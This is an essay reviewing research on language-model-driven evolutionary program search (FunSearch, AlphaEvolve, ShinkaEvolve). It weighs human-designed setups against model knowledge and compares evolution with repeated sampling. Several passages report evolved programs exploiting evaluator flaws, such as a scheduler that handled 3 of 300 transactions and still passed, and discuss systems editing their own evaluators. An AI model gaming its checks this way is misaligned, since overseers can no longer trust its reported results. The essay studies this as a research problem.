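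This is a weak reason. Codey was built on PaLM 2, a general language model, so it was trained on more than code. Knowledge that doesn't mention cap sets can also be useful for them. A programmer who has never heard of the problem may still think of treating coordinates symmetrically or working with remainders. Dean and Naibo are more persuasive when they ask for an explanation of the success, which they say might otherwise be luck. They suggest that a systematic account of how people and machines divide the work could help. Several experiments have since changed the human part of the work and measured the effect.

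### Removing the skeleton

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran one such test on their own system, FunSearch. With the usual skeleton, the model writes code that computes the priority of one vector at a time. They replaced it with a looser skeleton, for which the model had to write code that output the whole list of vectors in order. FunSearch found the full set I(15, 10) in none of five runs with the looser skeleton, compared with two of five with the usual one.

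Other weakened versions of FunSearch also failed in all five runs, so the average size of the sets is again better evidence than the number of failures. The team found the skeleton and the evolution of prompts particularly critical by that measure.

The looser version still contained much human design. It skipped every vector that broke a rule, and it kept the restriction to symmetric sets. The researchers had removed only the requirement to judge vectors one by one, and this made the search much worse. One likely reason is that a function of a single vector has to apply the same rule to every vector, while a program that outputs a list can put them in any order, and most orders are useless. If so, the skeleton included a mathematical guess that a good set follows a rule simple enough to apply to each vector separately.

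### Expert hints in the prompt

AlphaEvolve and its open versions need less of a skeleton, but people can put their knowledge into the prompt instead. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, measured how much this helps when packing 26 circles into a square. The standard prompt for this task in the open system ShinkaEvolve first tells the model that it is an expert in circle packing and gives the best known result. It then suggests using circles of different sizes, with the larger ones towards the centre, and warns that a purely hexagonal pattern may fail near the edges.

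It also recommends a standard optimization routine for finding the radii once the centres are fixed. The distances between centres are then known, so the rule against overlap becomes a set of linear constraints on the radii, and the routine finds the best radii exactly. With this mathematical shortcut, the search has to choose only the 52 coordinates of the centres instead of all 78 numbers.

With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known packing in all three runs. With a prompt that described the task and gave almost no advice, it did so in one of three. Everything else, including the starting program, stayed the same. Three runs per prompt are too few to estimate the effect reliably, and the one success shows that the model could reach the packing without the hints.

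The hints also went beyond facts about circles. When Gideoni and colleagues gave the same prompt to two simpler methods that use the model without selecting programs by score, the results got worse, falling from 2.632 to 2.626 for one and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for the other. They suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers had watched it fail and written advice against its particular mistakes. Part of ShinkaEvolve's apparent advantage may therefore come from people adjusting the prompt rather than from a better search algorithm. An earlier experiment by the same group also suggests that human help matters. When they gave independent sampling, the simplest method, a ready-made function that computes the best radii exactly, it matched ShinkaEvolve's packing within 1,000 samples.

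Users of AlphaEvolve report larger effects. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem, and insightful advice almost always improved the results significantly. The clearest case involves Nikodym sets, which are defined on a q-by-q grid where lines wrap around the edges, as in the cap set problem. A set of points is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. Mathematicians knew that when q is the square of a prime, the set can leave out about q^(3/2) of the q² points.

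Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q points. The researchers then ran it again and told it only that a set of the smaller size was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the known size. For q = 10,201 (101²), q^(3/2) is about eleven times q log q.

The hint gave the target but no method for reaching it. Someone had to know the target, which supports the second view. But AlphaEvolve found the construction itself, in several versions. A system that only guessed at random would not have benefited from being told that a better answer existed. The model could evidently generate useful ideas that it did not try until the prompt included the target.

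Another problem in the same study needed more guidance. The task was to place n thin triangles, each leaning at a slightly different angle, so that they overlap as much as possible and cover little area. For particular values of n, AlphaEvolve beat a construction by the mathematician Keich within five to ten steps, without hints. It did much worse when the researchers asked for one readable rule that works for every n. Its first rules fell short of Keich's, and after a hint to avoid rules of that type, its new ones did too. The researchers then suggested starting from Keich's construction, and AlphaEvolve extended it to values of n that are not powers of two. The researchers saw in plots that the new rule placed a triangle badly just above each power of two. They told AlphaEvolve to fix this, and it found a better rule. People supplied the central idea and found the flaw, while AlphaEvolve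 worked out both changes in code.

### Changing the formulation

The case for human insight is strongest for the problem's formulation, which determines what a search can find at all, while hints change where it looks first. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on the uncertainty inequality, a problem from the AlphaEvolve paper. It concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Under certain conditions, if one stays non-negative beyond a distance A from zero and the other beyond a distance B, then A × B is at least some constant C. The exact value of C is unknown, but every suitable function gives an upper limit for it, so the goal is to find a function with a small A × B.

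Google DeepMind's team took their formulation from a mathematics paper of 2017. It considers only functions of the form

f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) · exp(−πx²),

where the H's are standard polynomials, named after Hermite and evaluated at √(2π)·x. Any such function equals its own Fourier transform, and requiring f(0) = 0 takes care of the remaining condition. That leaves three numbers to choose. The mathematicians had reached 0.3523 by ordinary numerical work, and AlphaEvolve lowered this to 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and the two simpler methods all arrived at 0.3521 as well.

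Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms instead of four and rescaled the polynomials, because the original version became numerically unstable at high orders. With the same budget of $20 each, all three methods reached 0.3482. This gain of 0.0039 is about twenty times the 0.0002 that search had achieved within the old formulation.

| Form of the function | Who searched | Upper limit for C |
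|---|---|---|
| Four Hermite terms | Mathematicians, 2017 | 0.3523 |
| Four Hermite terms | AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and two simpler methods | 0.3521 |
| Eight Hermite terms | ShinkaEvolve and two simpler methods | 0.3482 |
| Laguerre polynomials, 12 chosen double roots | AlphaEvolve | 0.3216 |

The last row comes from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, where people told AlphaEvolve to use a different family of polynomials and to choose, instead of the coefficients, the points where the function touches zero without crossing it. This formulation also came from earlier mathematicians, who had already reached 0.3283 with it. Others have since announced a limit of 0.3102. So the reformulation by Gideoni and colleagues did not set a record, but the table strengthens their point, because most of the progress came from changes in what people asked the search to choose.

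However, the uncertainty inequality is a favourable example for this argument. With only three numbers to choose, any competent search will get close to the best possible answer, and after that only a new formulation can help. Gideoni and colleagues tested three more problems using deliberately worse formulations. For example, when they forbade circles with a radius above 0.1, all the methods found the same packing, with a total of 2.514 instead of about 2.636. This confirms that restricting the formulation lowers the best possible score, but not that every search gets close to that score when the space is large. On some of the harder problems in their study, the methods reached very different scores.

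### Whether the system could write its own set-up

Human scientists also work within formulations they inherit. The researcher who held the record for the cap set capacity before FunSearch had used a SAT solver to look for admissible sets, a concept that earlier mathematicians had developed. Nobody would say that this researcher contributed no insight because the concept already existed, and FunSearch should be judged by the same standard. But a mathematician who gets stuck can drop the formulation and try another, as Ellenberg and the FunSearch team did with symmetric sets. FunSearch could not do this because its skeleton and evaluator were fixed.

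Later systems have some of this freedom. AlphaEvolve can rewrite most of a program, so it often chooses the search method that a person would have had to build into FunSearch's skeleton. But a person still prepares the task. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to computing on encrypted data, describes a workflow that begins with a programmer supplying expert instructions, starting code and an evaluator.

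Some systems from 2026 automate part of this preparation. In *EvoX* (2026), a language model reads the problem description and writes the instructions for different kinds of change. The system also revises its search strategy during a run, including the rules for choosing which program to change and which others to show the model. This automates much of the tuning that Davis worried about. The evaluator still comes from outside the system, so EvoX can get better at searching for what people asked for, but it cannot decide that the goal should be different. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) gives language models more freedom by having agents design and run experiments. Given that freedom, its developers sensibly published audits of access to the evaluation along with their code.

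Letting a system change its evaluator is harder, because the easiest way to raise a score is to make the test easier. The programs that exploited flaws in AlphaEvolve's evaluators did so without permission to edit them. Researchers have begun to work on the problem. *VeriEvolve* (2026), which puts the evaluator first in evolving agents that use tools, cites a project that evolves agents and their evaluators together. But Gideoni and colleagues still describe the search space, domain knowledge and evaluation method as typically designed by hand, and they leave opening these to the search for future work.

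In mathematics, a system could gain much of this freedom without changing the test. An evaluator for the uncertainty inequality could accept any function that meets the stated conditions, instead of a list of three coefficients. It would be harder to write, because it would have to check those conditions reliably for functions of any form. But the number of terms and the family of polynomials would then be part of the program, so the proposer could change them. A language model might well suggest going from four terms to eight. The second view is right that people supplied much of the insight in these experiments, but this is partly because of how they divided the work between themselves and the system, and a different evaluator would change that division.

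## The view that search and understanding differ only by degree

The first two views differ on whether the insight comes from the model or from people, but in both it is separate from the search. The third view, which is much older than language models, is that there is no sharp line between insight and search. On this view, every problem solver generates possible solutions and tests them, and knowledge makes the good ones come up earlier. Random edits and a mathematician's ideas then differ only in how many attempts they take, on average, to reach a good solution.

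### Newell and Simon on search and knowledge

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, set out the view in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They described a problem as a test that recognizes a solution and a generator that produces candidates. These correspond to the evaluator and the proposer. No system can try every candidate, so a good one generates actual solutions early, and Newell and Simon equated intelligence with success at this.

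Newell and Simon illustrated the idea with linear equations, such as 5x + 3 = 2x + 15. One generator could produce numbers and substitute each into the equation until the two sides are equal. A better one compares the equation with the form of a solution, "x = some number", and removes the differences. It subtracts 2x from both sides, then subtracts 3, then divides by 3 to reach x = 4 without producing a wrong candidate. They still counted this as search, but with a single branch at each step because the generator contains the relevant algebra.

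Chess lies in between. Some chess programs of Newell and Simon's time examined a million branches or more before a move, while the best human players seldom explored more than a hundred. Much of the masters' advantage came from recognizing patterns, and Newell and Simon estimated that playing at that level might require knowing around 50,000 of them. A language model that has learned common patterns of code may need less search for a similar reason.

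Newell and Simon also concluded that the amount of search does not show how much intelligence a system used. The more informative figure is how much search the problem would have taken without the system's knowledge. Judging whether FunSearch's million samples are many or few therefore requires comparing them with the number another proposer would need.

### Campbell on blind variation

Sixteen years earlier, the psychologist Donald Campbell had taken a more radical position, arguing that creative thought depends on blind variation and selective retention, in which a thinker produces variations without knowing which will work and keeps those that do. *Without Miracles* quotes his claim that this process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell called variation and selection the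 form of explanation best suited to cases of fit, such as an organism's fit with its environment. If Campbell was right, calling FunSearch's proposals blind would not distinguish them from a mathematician's.

An obvious objection to Campbell's position is that people seldom try things at random. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, which defends the position, concedes that someone with a practical problem usually has expectations about what will work, but replies that these come from remembering what worked in earlier trial and error. The reply extends to language models, because programmers found out by trial and error which code works, and the models learned from the code they kept.

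This defence makes the theory hard to test. If earlier trials can account for any amount of foresight, no experiment on a proposer could count against the theory. *Without Miracles* discusses the related worry that the theory may be true by definition, but holds that it also has a form that evidence could refute. Neural network training looks like a counterexample. It starts from random weights but then calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, so the network acquires knowledge with little blind variation. A defender could answer that people discovered this procedure by trial and error, so the blind variation happened earlier. In any case, the origin of a proposer's knowledge does not affect how many attempts it needs today.

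Gabora (2013), a critic of Campbell, rejects the comparison with natural selection for another reason. An artist makes sketches one after another, and each sketch changes the standard for judging the next, so the sketches do not compete like members of one generation. This objection does not apply to FunSearch, whose evaluator scores every program by the same rule.

In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton suggests that the dispute has lasted so long because neither side defined blindness or creativity properly. He describes each idea by three quantities: how likely the thinker is to produce it, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the thinker knows about its usefulness beforehand. This separates knowledge from habit, since a proposer may frequently write a good program without having any information that it will score well. In the experiment by Ellenberg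 and colleagues, for example, the unprompted primality tests were likely and useful proposals, but the model had no information showing that they were the right ones.

### The bitter lesson and language models

Search and knowledge can substitute for each other. Newell and Simon expected adding knowledge to be more productive, and they considered brute force an unpromising way to play good chess. But in 1997, a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

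In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, presented this as part of a pattern in seventy years of AI research. Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from general methods that could use more computing as it became cheaper. In a 1970s competition, for example, speech recognizers with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.

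Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing. Learning makes later proposals better informed, so the essay does not defend blind proposals. It argues against building in human knowledge by hand. Sutton wants agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

A language-model proposer only partly fits Sutton's argument. It learned about Python and Kalman filters through a general learning method and a huge amount of computing, as Sutton recommends, rather than from hand-written rules. But it learned from human writing and code, so it does contain what people have discovered. AutoML-Zero, which makes random edits to programs, is closer to what Sutton asked for, but random edits did much worse than the language model in FunSearch.

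In *Richard Sutton*, Patel's podcast interview from September 2025, Sutton called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another example of the lesson. When Patel asked why such systems could not start from a language model, Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle but has always turned out badly in practice.

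Sutton also denied that language models provide a useful prior. A prior is an initial belief that one can later check, and Sutton argued that nothing in a language model's training defines the right thing to say. This argument has little force against evolutionary program search, where the evaluator defines what counts as a good answer and checks every proposal. Sutton made a similar exception for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He also argued that language models do not change when something unexpected happens, and this criticism does apply to FunSearch. Its archive changed during the search, but the model learned nothing from its failed programs.

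In July 2026, Sutton announced a new company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning as they act. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the same year, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint is that they learn in the wrong way, which more of the same learning would not fix, so he sees more than a difference of degree, even though his estimate sounds like one.

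### The no-free-lunch theorem

Sutton prefers general methods, but in 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a limit on how general a search method can be, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. For a finite set of candidates, any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well after the same number of tests, averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates.

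If three candidates each score either 0 or 1, for example, there are eight possible assignments of scores. Whichever candidate a method tests first scores 1 in four of them. In the other four, whichever candidate it tests next scores 1 in two. Every method therefore finds a 1 within two tests in exactly six of the eight cases, since one candidate's score carries no information about the others.

A search that beats chance must therefore suit its problems, and it will do worse on others. Selection among random edits, for instance, works only where a program's score helps predict its variants' scores. Newell and Simon had made the same point informally, arguing that no solver can show more intelligence than another if solutions are scattered at random.

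But the theorem does not show that a useful search has to be narrow. It averages over all possible assignments of scores equally, and nearly all of them have no pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list of scores. The problems people pose belong to this small minority. For example, the cap set evaluator is a short program, but a list of the scores of all possible priority functions would be too long to write down. So a language model could in principle beat random edits on every problem people will pose, and do worse only on problems nobody would pose. The theorem also holds whether training, evolution or a person's choices fitted the proposer to its problems, so it does not favour any of the three views.

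### Measuring the advantage in bits

There is a simple way to put a number on how well a proposer suits a problem. Suppose that each proposal solves the problem with probability p, independently of the others. The expected number of trials, n, is then 1/p. The search always makes one trial, and with probability 1 − p it is back where it started, so n = 1 + (1 − p)n, which gives n = 1/p. If two proposers succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the advantage of the first over the second, in bits, is

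log₂(p₁ / p₂).

Each bit halves the expected number of trials.

Suppose that one in 2²⁰ of a language model's proposals solves a problem, compared with one in 2⁴⁰ random edits. The model needs about a million trials on average and the random edits about 1.1 trillion, so the model has an advantage of 20 bits. Even if each of its trials takes 10,000 times as much compute, the model still uses about 100 times less compute overall. It would break even with an advantage of about 13 bits. One could fairly describe this model both as making a million guesses, nearly all of them wrong, and as having knowledge that shortens the search by a factor of a million.

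Bits can also measure what people contribute. A skeleton that makes every proposer a thousand times more likely to succeed contributes about ten bits. In principle, the disagreement between the first two views then becomes a question of how many bits came from the model and how many from people.

Each proposal in an evolutionary search builds on earlier ones, so the trials are not independent. Suppose a solution requires five improvements, and each proposal has one chance in a thousand of making the next one. Finding all five at once would take about 10¹⁵ trials, but a loop that can keep each improvement as it comes needs only about 5,000. The proposer is the same in both cases, so the whole difference, about 38 bits, comes from selection and from an evaluator that rewards partial progress.

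Dependence between proposals can also slow a search. A model that keeps seeing similar examples may write near-copies of the same program, so its later proposals are less likely to succeed than its first ones. If a proposer cannot write the required program, its p is zero and the formula gives no finite answer. A better comparison would give both proposers the same programs from a fixed archive and count how often each improves on them. This would still measure only one step, and a program with a higher score can lead to no further improvement.

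### Explaining, transferring and predicting failure

A proposer that had memorized the record program for cap sets in eight dimensions would need only one trial, the fewest possible, even if it contained no information about why the program works. So the number of trials doesn't measure everything people mean by understanding.

An example from Newell and Simon's lecture shows what an explanation adds. Thirty-two dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover a chessboard exactly. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could show this by trying every arrangement. But it also follows from the colours of the squares. The missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. This argument explains why no arrangement works, and it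 also proves the same result for every larger board with an even number of squares on each side.

Newell and Simon suggested that finding such an argument may still be search, but through ways of describing the problem rather than arrangements of dominoes. They admitted that this kind of search was largely unexplored. People did this kind of work for FunSearch. To show that it differs from ordinary search only by degree, someone would have to specify the candidate descriptions and how to score them before the problem is solved.

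Transfer to new problems fits the third view more easily, because researchers can measure a proposer's advantage across a family of related problems instead of on a single problem. A memorized program loses its advantage when the problem changes, much as the models' head start on primes shrank when the target moved by five. A smaller advantage that persists through such changes is better evidence of understanding than a larger one that disappears.

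People who understand a method can often also tell in advance when it will fail, and so rule out many candidates without testing them. Simonton distinguishes this prior knowledge of an idea's usefulness from the probability of producing the idea. FunSearch ran every program without having its model forecast the results. Researchers could test for this knowledge by having a model predict each program's score before the evaluator runs it. Sutton told Patel that language models make no real predictions about what will happen, and Patel replied that one can ask them for a prediction. Forecasts vary in accuracy, so this ability is also a matter of degree. But the number of trials does not measure it, because a proposer might find good programs quickly and still be unable to tell which of them will work.

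## Does evolution add anything to repeated sampling from the same model?

In the example of five successive improvements, selection contributed about 38 bits and the proposer stayed the same. To measure selection's contribution in practice, researchers compare evolution with independent sampling, which uses the same model, evaluator and problem. The model writes every program from the same prompt, and the researchers keep the best one. If evolution does better, the loop adds something that the model lacks; otherwise, the results come from the model's prior and the problem's formulation.

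Comparing evolution with refinement helps to show what evolution adds to repeated sampling. In refinement, the model revises one program several times, using feedback from running it. Evolution provides this feedback too, along with an archive of other programs as examples.

### Comparisons at equal numbers of programs

Evolution clearly did better than repeated sampling in the early tests. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch with its usual model, skeleton and evaluator but generated every program from the initial prompt. None of five runs found the full admissible set I(15, 10), which the complete system found in two of five. A version with one population instead of ten also never found the full set, but it did find large ones. Building on earlier programs therefore mattered more than keeping populations separate.

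This test put independent sampling at a disadvantage. FunSearch's initial prompt contained little more than a function header and a body that returned 0, so the model got most of its information about the task from the evolved examples. But in 2025, Novikov and colleagues ran a similar test on AlphaEvolve, whose prompts can explain the problem, and the version without evolution again did clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers.

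Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, tested independent sampling with many more samples, asking GPT-3.5 for up to 100,000 programs on each of four problems: the admissible set above, two versions of packing items into bins as they arrive, and finding a short route through 100 cities. They compared this with a simple loop that shows the model the best program so far and replaces it whenever a new one scores better. After 500 queries, the loop's results were better on average than the top programs from 100,000 independent queries.

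Stronger models did not improve independent sampling in that study. With 10,000 queries each, eight models ranging from StarCoder to GPT-4 all ended between 4.2% and 4.6% short of the best known results. Zhang and colleagues also ran FunSearch and two other evolutionary systems, and no system did best on every problem. The simple loop was competitive on all but one problem. So there was already good evidence in 2024 that building on the best program helps, but much less evidence that elaborate ways of doing so help more.

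More recent comparisons still favour evolution when both methods produce the same number of programs, but sometimes only slightly. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, Pirazzini and Lange (2026) searched for faster ways to fit a linear relationship to data. Evolution and independent sampling each produced 200 programs from the same starting program. On one task, the evolved program ran 1.71 times as fast as the starting program and the sampled one ran 1.48 times as fast, so the evolved program was about 16% faster than the sampled one.

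Pirazzini and Lange also divided the 200 programs among several shorter evolutionary searches. On another task, two searches of 100 programs each did worse than independent sampling, while one search of 200 did better, so how they ran evolution mattered about as much as whether they used it. The prompt mattered more than either, since 200 independent samples brought no improvement when they gave the model a more basic starting program and less context.

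*CodeEvolve* found a larger effect in an ablation with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model. Only the complete system beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing 32 circles into a square. A plain evolutionary loop and a version that kept returning to the initial prompt both fell short. The complete system also had the best single result on every other problem in the ablation, though not the best average on two of them. Each version had only three runs. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs that divide a mobile network's capacity, evolution kept improving over 64 proposals, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few.

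### Comparisons at equal cost

Comparing evolution with independent sampling by the number of programs written favours evolution. Each evolutionary program takes more computation because the model has to process earlier programs in every prompt. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. They used the logs of 600 runs in which three evolutionary systems worked on five tasks with GPT-5 mini. On average, an evolutionary proposal used 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample. If the trials were independent, a proposal would have to be 5.7 times as likely to succeed to match independent sampling on the same number of tokens, an advantage of about 2.5 bits.

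Oved and colleagues then gave evolution and repeated sampling the same number of tokens. Evolution did at most 5% better in 12 of the 15 pairings of a system with a task, and slightly worse in one of those 12. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it did 23% to 28% better. That problem asks for points in a triangle such that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

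Their paper emphasizes how many tokens proposals use, but its results suggest that the choice of task matters more. Evolution led by an average of 9% when both methods generated the same number of programs, and by 7% when they used the same number of tokens. Matching tokens gave independent sampling more programs, but these added little because its scores had mostly levelled off. On the Heilbronn problem, the last doubling of samples raised the best score by 1.4%. Even if each further doubling added as much, sampling would need about fifteen of them to catch up, or some 30,000 times as many programs.

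A lead of less than 5% can also matter. On circle packing, evolution led repeated sampling by 1% to 4%, and the last doubling of samples added nothing. AlphaEvolve beat the previous record for 26 circles by less than 0.1%.

Selection also spreads programs that exploit mistakes in the evaluator. On a transaction-scheduling task, one evolutionary system seemed to beat independent sampling by a factor of five. But its best program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator accepted it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the lead shrank to 2%.

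Gideoni and colleagues instead set the budget in dollars, giving each method $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert advice. They used ShinkaEvolve as the evolutionary method because AlphaEvolve is not public. ShinkaEvolve produced 500 to 800 programs per problem, while independent sampling produced 2,000.

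They also tested conditioned sampling, which shows the model earlier programs without preferring those that scored well. The model wrote programs in batches of 20. From the second batch on, the prompt included three programs chosen at random from those in the previous batch that had run, with their scores. After ten batches the model started again with no earlier programs in the prompt. It wrote 1,200 programs in all.

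| Problem | Better if | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
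| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Spacing of 16 points | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn problem, 11 points | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Conditioned sampling won on four, tied on two and lost on three. Using scores to choose which earlier programs the model sees, as ShinkaEvolve does, therefore brought no clear advantage at this budget, though these results do not show that a model does equally well without seeing earlier programs. On the Heilbronn problem, where evolution had its largest lead in the token study, independent sampling again did worst, but conditioned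 sampling matched AlphaEvolve.

On circle packing, independent sampling came within 0.2% of ShinkaEvolve's result, a much smaller gap than in the study by Oved and colleagues. The two studies used different models and prompts, so evolution's advantage on the same kind of problem seems to depend heavily on how good the model's first attempts are.

The kissing problem is the main exception. It asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, neither simple method got beyond 438, while AlphaEvolve reached 593, one more than the previous record. Gideoni and colleagues explain that models often start by writing out the spheres' positions directly instead of extending known constructions. But ShinkaEvolve, which also uses selection, reached only 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so its lead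 of 155 spheres over the simple methods cannot be credited to evolution alone.

Results from other fields show where feedback and selection matter. Researchers compared two simple methods with AIDE, an agent built for machine-learning competitions. Across ten competitions, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two, while conditioned sampling did so in six. First drafts almost never ran, so the researchers had to let both simple methods debug their programs. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

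Gideoni and colleagues also used the methods to design workflows in which a small model answers competition mathematics questions in several steps. The scores were so noisy that the searches mostly selected workflows that had scored well by chance. In more careful testing, a workflow from ShinkaEvolve had a 49% chance of beating one from independent sampling.

### Revising one program without an archive

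The clearest evidence about archives comes from *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), which counted tokens and included refinement. The study used 40 problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming contest problems with no known exact solution, such as finding an efficient patrol route for a car with a camera. Each method had 600,000 tokens per problem, which cost about four dollars with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each method could use results from five public test cases during its search, and hidden cases determined the final score.

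In independent refinement, the model wrote a program from the problem statement and revised it over the next five turns. Before each revision, it saw the best program so far in that attempt, with its scores, running time and error messages. It also saw the latest revision if that had not improved on the best program. After six turns, the search started again from the problem statement.

Xu and colleagues compared this with independent sampling and with their own port of ShinkaEvolve. They also tested FlashEvolve, a refinement method they designed, which starts most new attempts from the best program found so far and tries a different algorithm when progress stalls.

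| Method | Programs tested per problem | Tokens per program | Points behind independent refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | 54 | 11,000 | – |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 15,000 | 18 |
| Independent sampling | 96 | 6,000 | 133 |
| ShinkaEvolve port | 27 | 22,000 | 158 |

With three runs per method, the study can reliably detect differences of about 61 points or more, so the gap between the two refinement methods may be chance, while the other two gaps are probably real. Independent sampling tested the most programs but never revised any. The port revised its programs, but examples from the archive filled almost half of each prompt, so it could test only 27. A port of OpenEvolve, run separately with 50 public cases, tested 26 programs and scored 207 points below independent refinement.

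The extra tokens used by the archive explain only part of this. In an earlier batch of runs, Xu and colleagues gave the ShinkaEvolve port twice as many tokens. It then tested 47 programs and still scored 108 points below FlashEvolve, which had tested 39. So the port also gained less from each program, possibly because the model attends less to the faults of the program it is revising when the prompt is full of different ones. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

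Refinement still involves selection, because each turn starts from the best program so far. It resembles the simple loop that beat independent sampling in the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues. This kind of search is evolution with a population of one, and it seems to provide most of the benefit. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proposes a similarly simple method that keeps the model fixed and changes only the program. In its experiments, this worked better than retraining the model during the search or randomly changing its weights.

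Independent refinement's lead over independent sampling is less certain outside ALE-Bench and Claude. On the same problems, it led by 78 points with GPT-5.2 but only 25 with Gemini 3 Flash. On 36 other optimization problems, independent refinement scored 87.4% of a reference value and independent sampling scored 84.8%. On ten contests held after Claude's stated knowledge cutoff, independent sampling led by 75.2% to 73.2%, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

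### Selecting examples and showing scores

The evaluator's scores determine which programs enter a prompt, and many systems also include the scores in the prompt. *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) tested these two uses separately in an AlphaEvolve-style search on five tasks, which included packing hexagons and finding formulas that fit data. One version still chose high-scoring examples but left their scores out of the prompt, while another included the scores but chose the examples at random.

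Hiding the scores from the model lowered results by less than 3% on four tasks and raised them slightly on the fifth, while choosing examples at random lowered them by between 9% and 46%. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the model improves programs by reusing patterns from good examples, not by working out from the scores which changes help. The model cannot tell from a score such as 0.95 why a program did well.

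Error messages are more informative than scores and pass counts alone. When Xu and colleagues reduced the feedback during refinement to the total score and the number of test cases passed, the share of partly failing programs that the model fully repaired in its next turn fell from 52% to 36%. Final scores also fell, though by too little to rule out chance.

Random examples failed in Jiang and colleagues' search but worked in conditioned sampling, probably because the two methods drew on different programs. Conditioned sampling used only working programs from the latest batch, and a capable model had written each one as a complete solution. It also restarted several times, so a poor batch could not spoil the whole search. Jiang and colleagues drew from the whole history of one search, which may contain many weak programs. If this explanation is right, selection matters most when the archive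 holds many weak programs.

### Budgets, ports and problems near their ceiling

These budgets may be too small to show what evolution can do. FunSearch's record cap set of 512 vectors appeared in only 4 of 140 experiments, and a typical search used about a million programs. A comparison that stops after a few hundred programs could easily miss such a result. In the token study by Oved and colleagues, evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so they describe its leads as lower bounds. The ShinkaEvolve port likewise gained 54 points when Xu and colleagues doubled its budget.

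Gideoni and colleagues reply that their budgets equal or exceed those usual in the field. For example, ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing search cost about $12. They also cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple evolutionary loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. The study answers the objection for elaborate designs, but its simple loop still used evolution, so it does not show that independent sampling keeps up with evolution at larger budgets.

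Researchers may also run other people's systems badly. The ported systems in the ALE-Bench study started from the problem statement, whereas the runs behind ShinkaEvolve's published results on that benchmark started from programs that another agent had written. A system designed to improve good programs may do poorly when it has to write the first one itself. This is less of a concern with Gideoni and colleagues' study, because they adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour and one of its developers helped with the runs.

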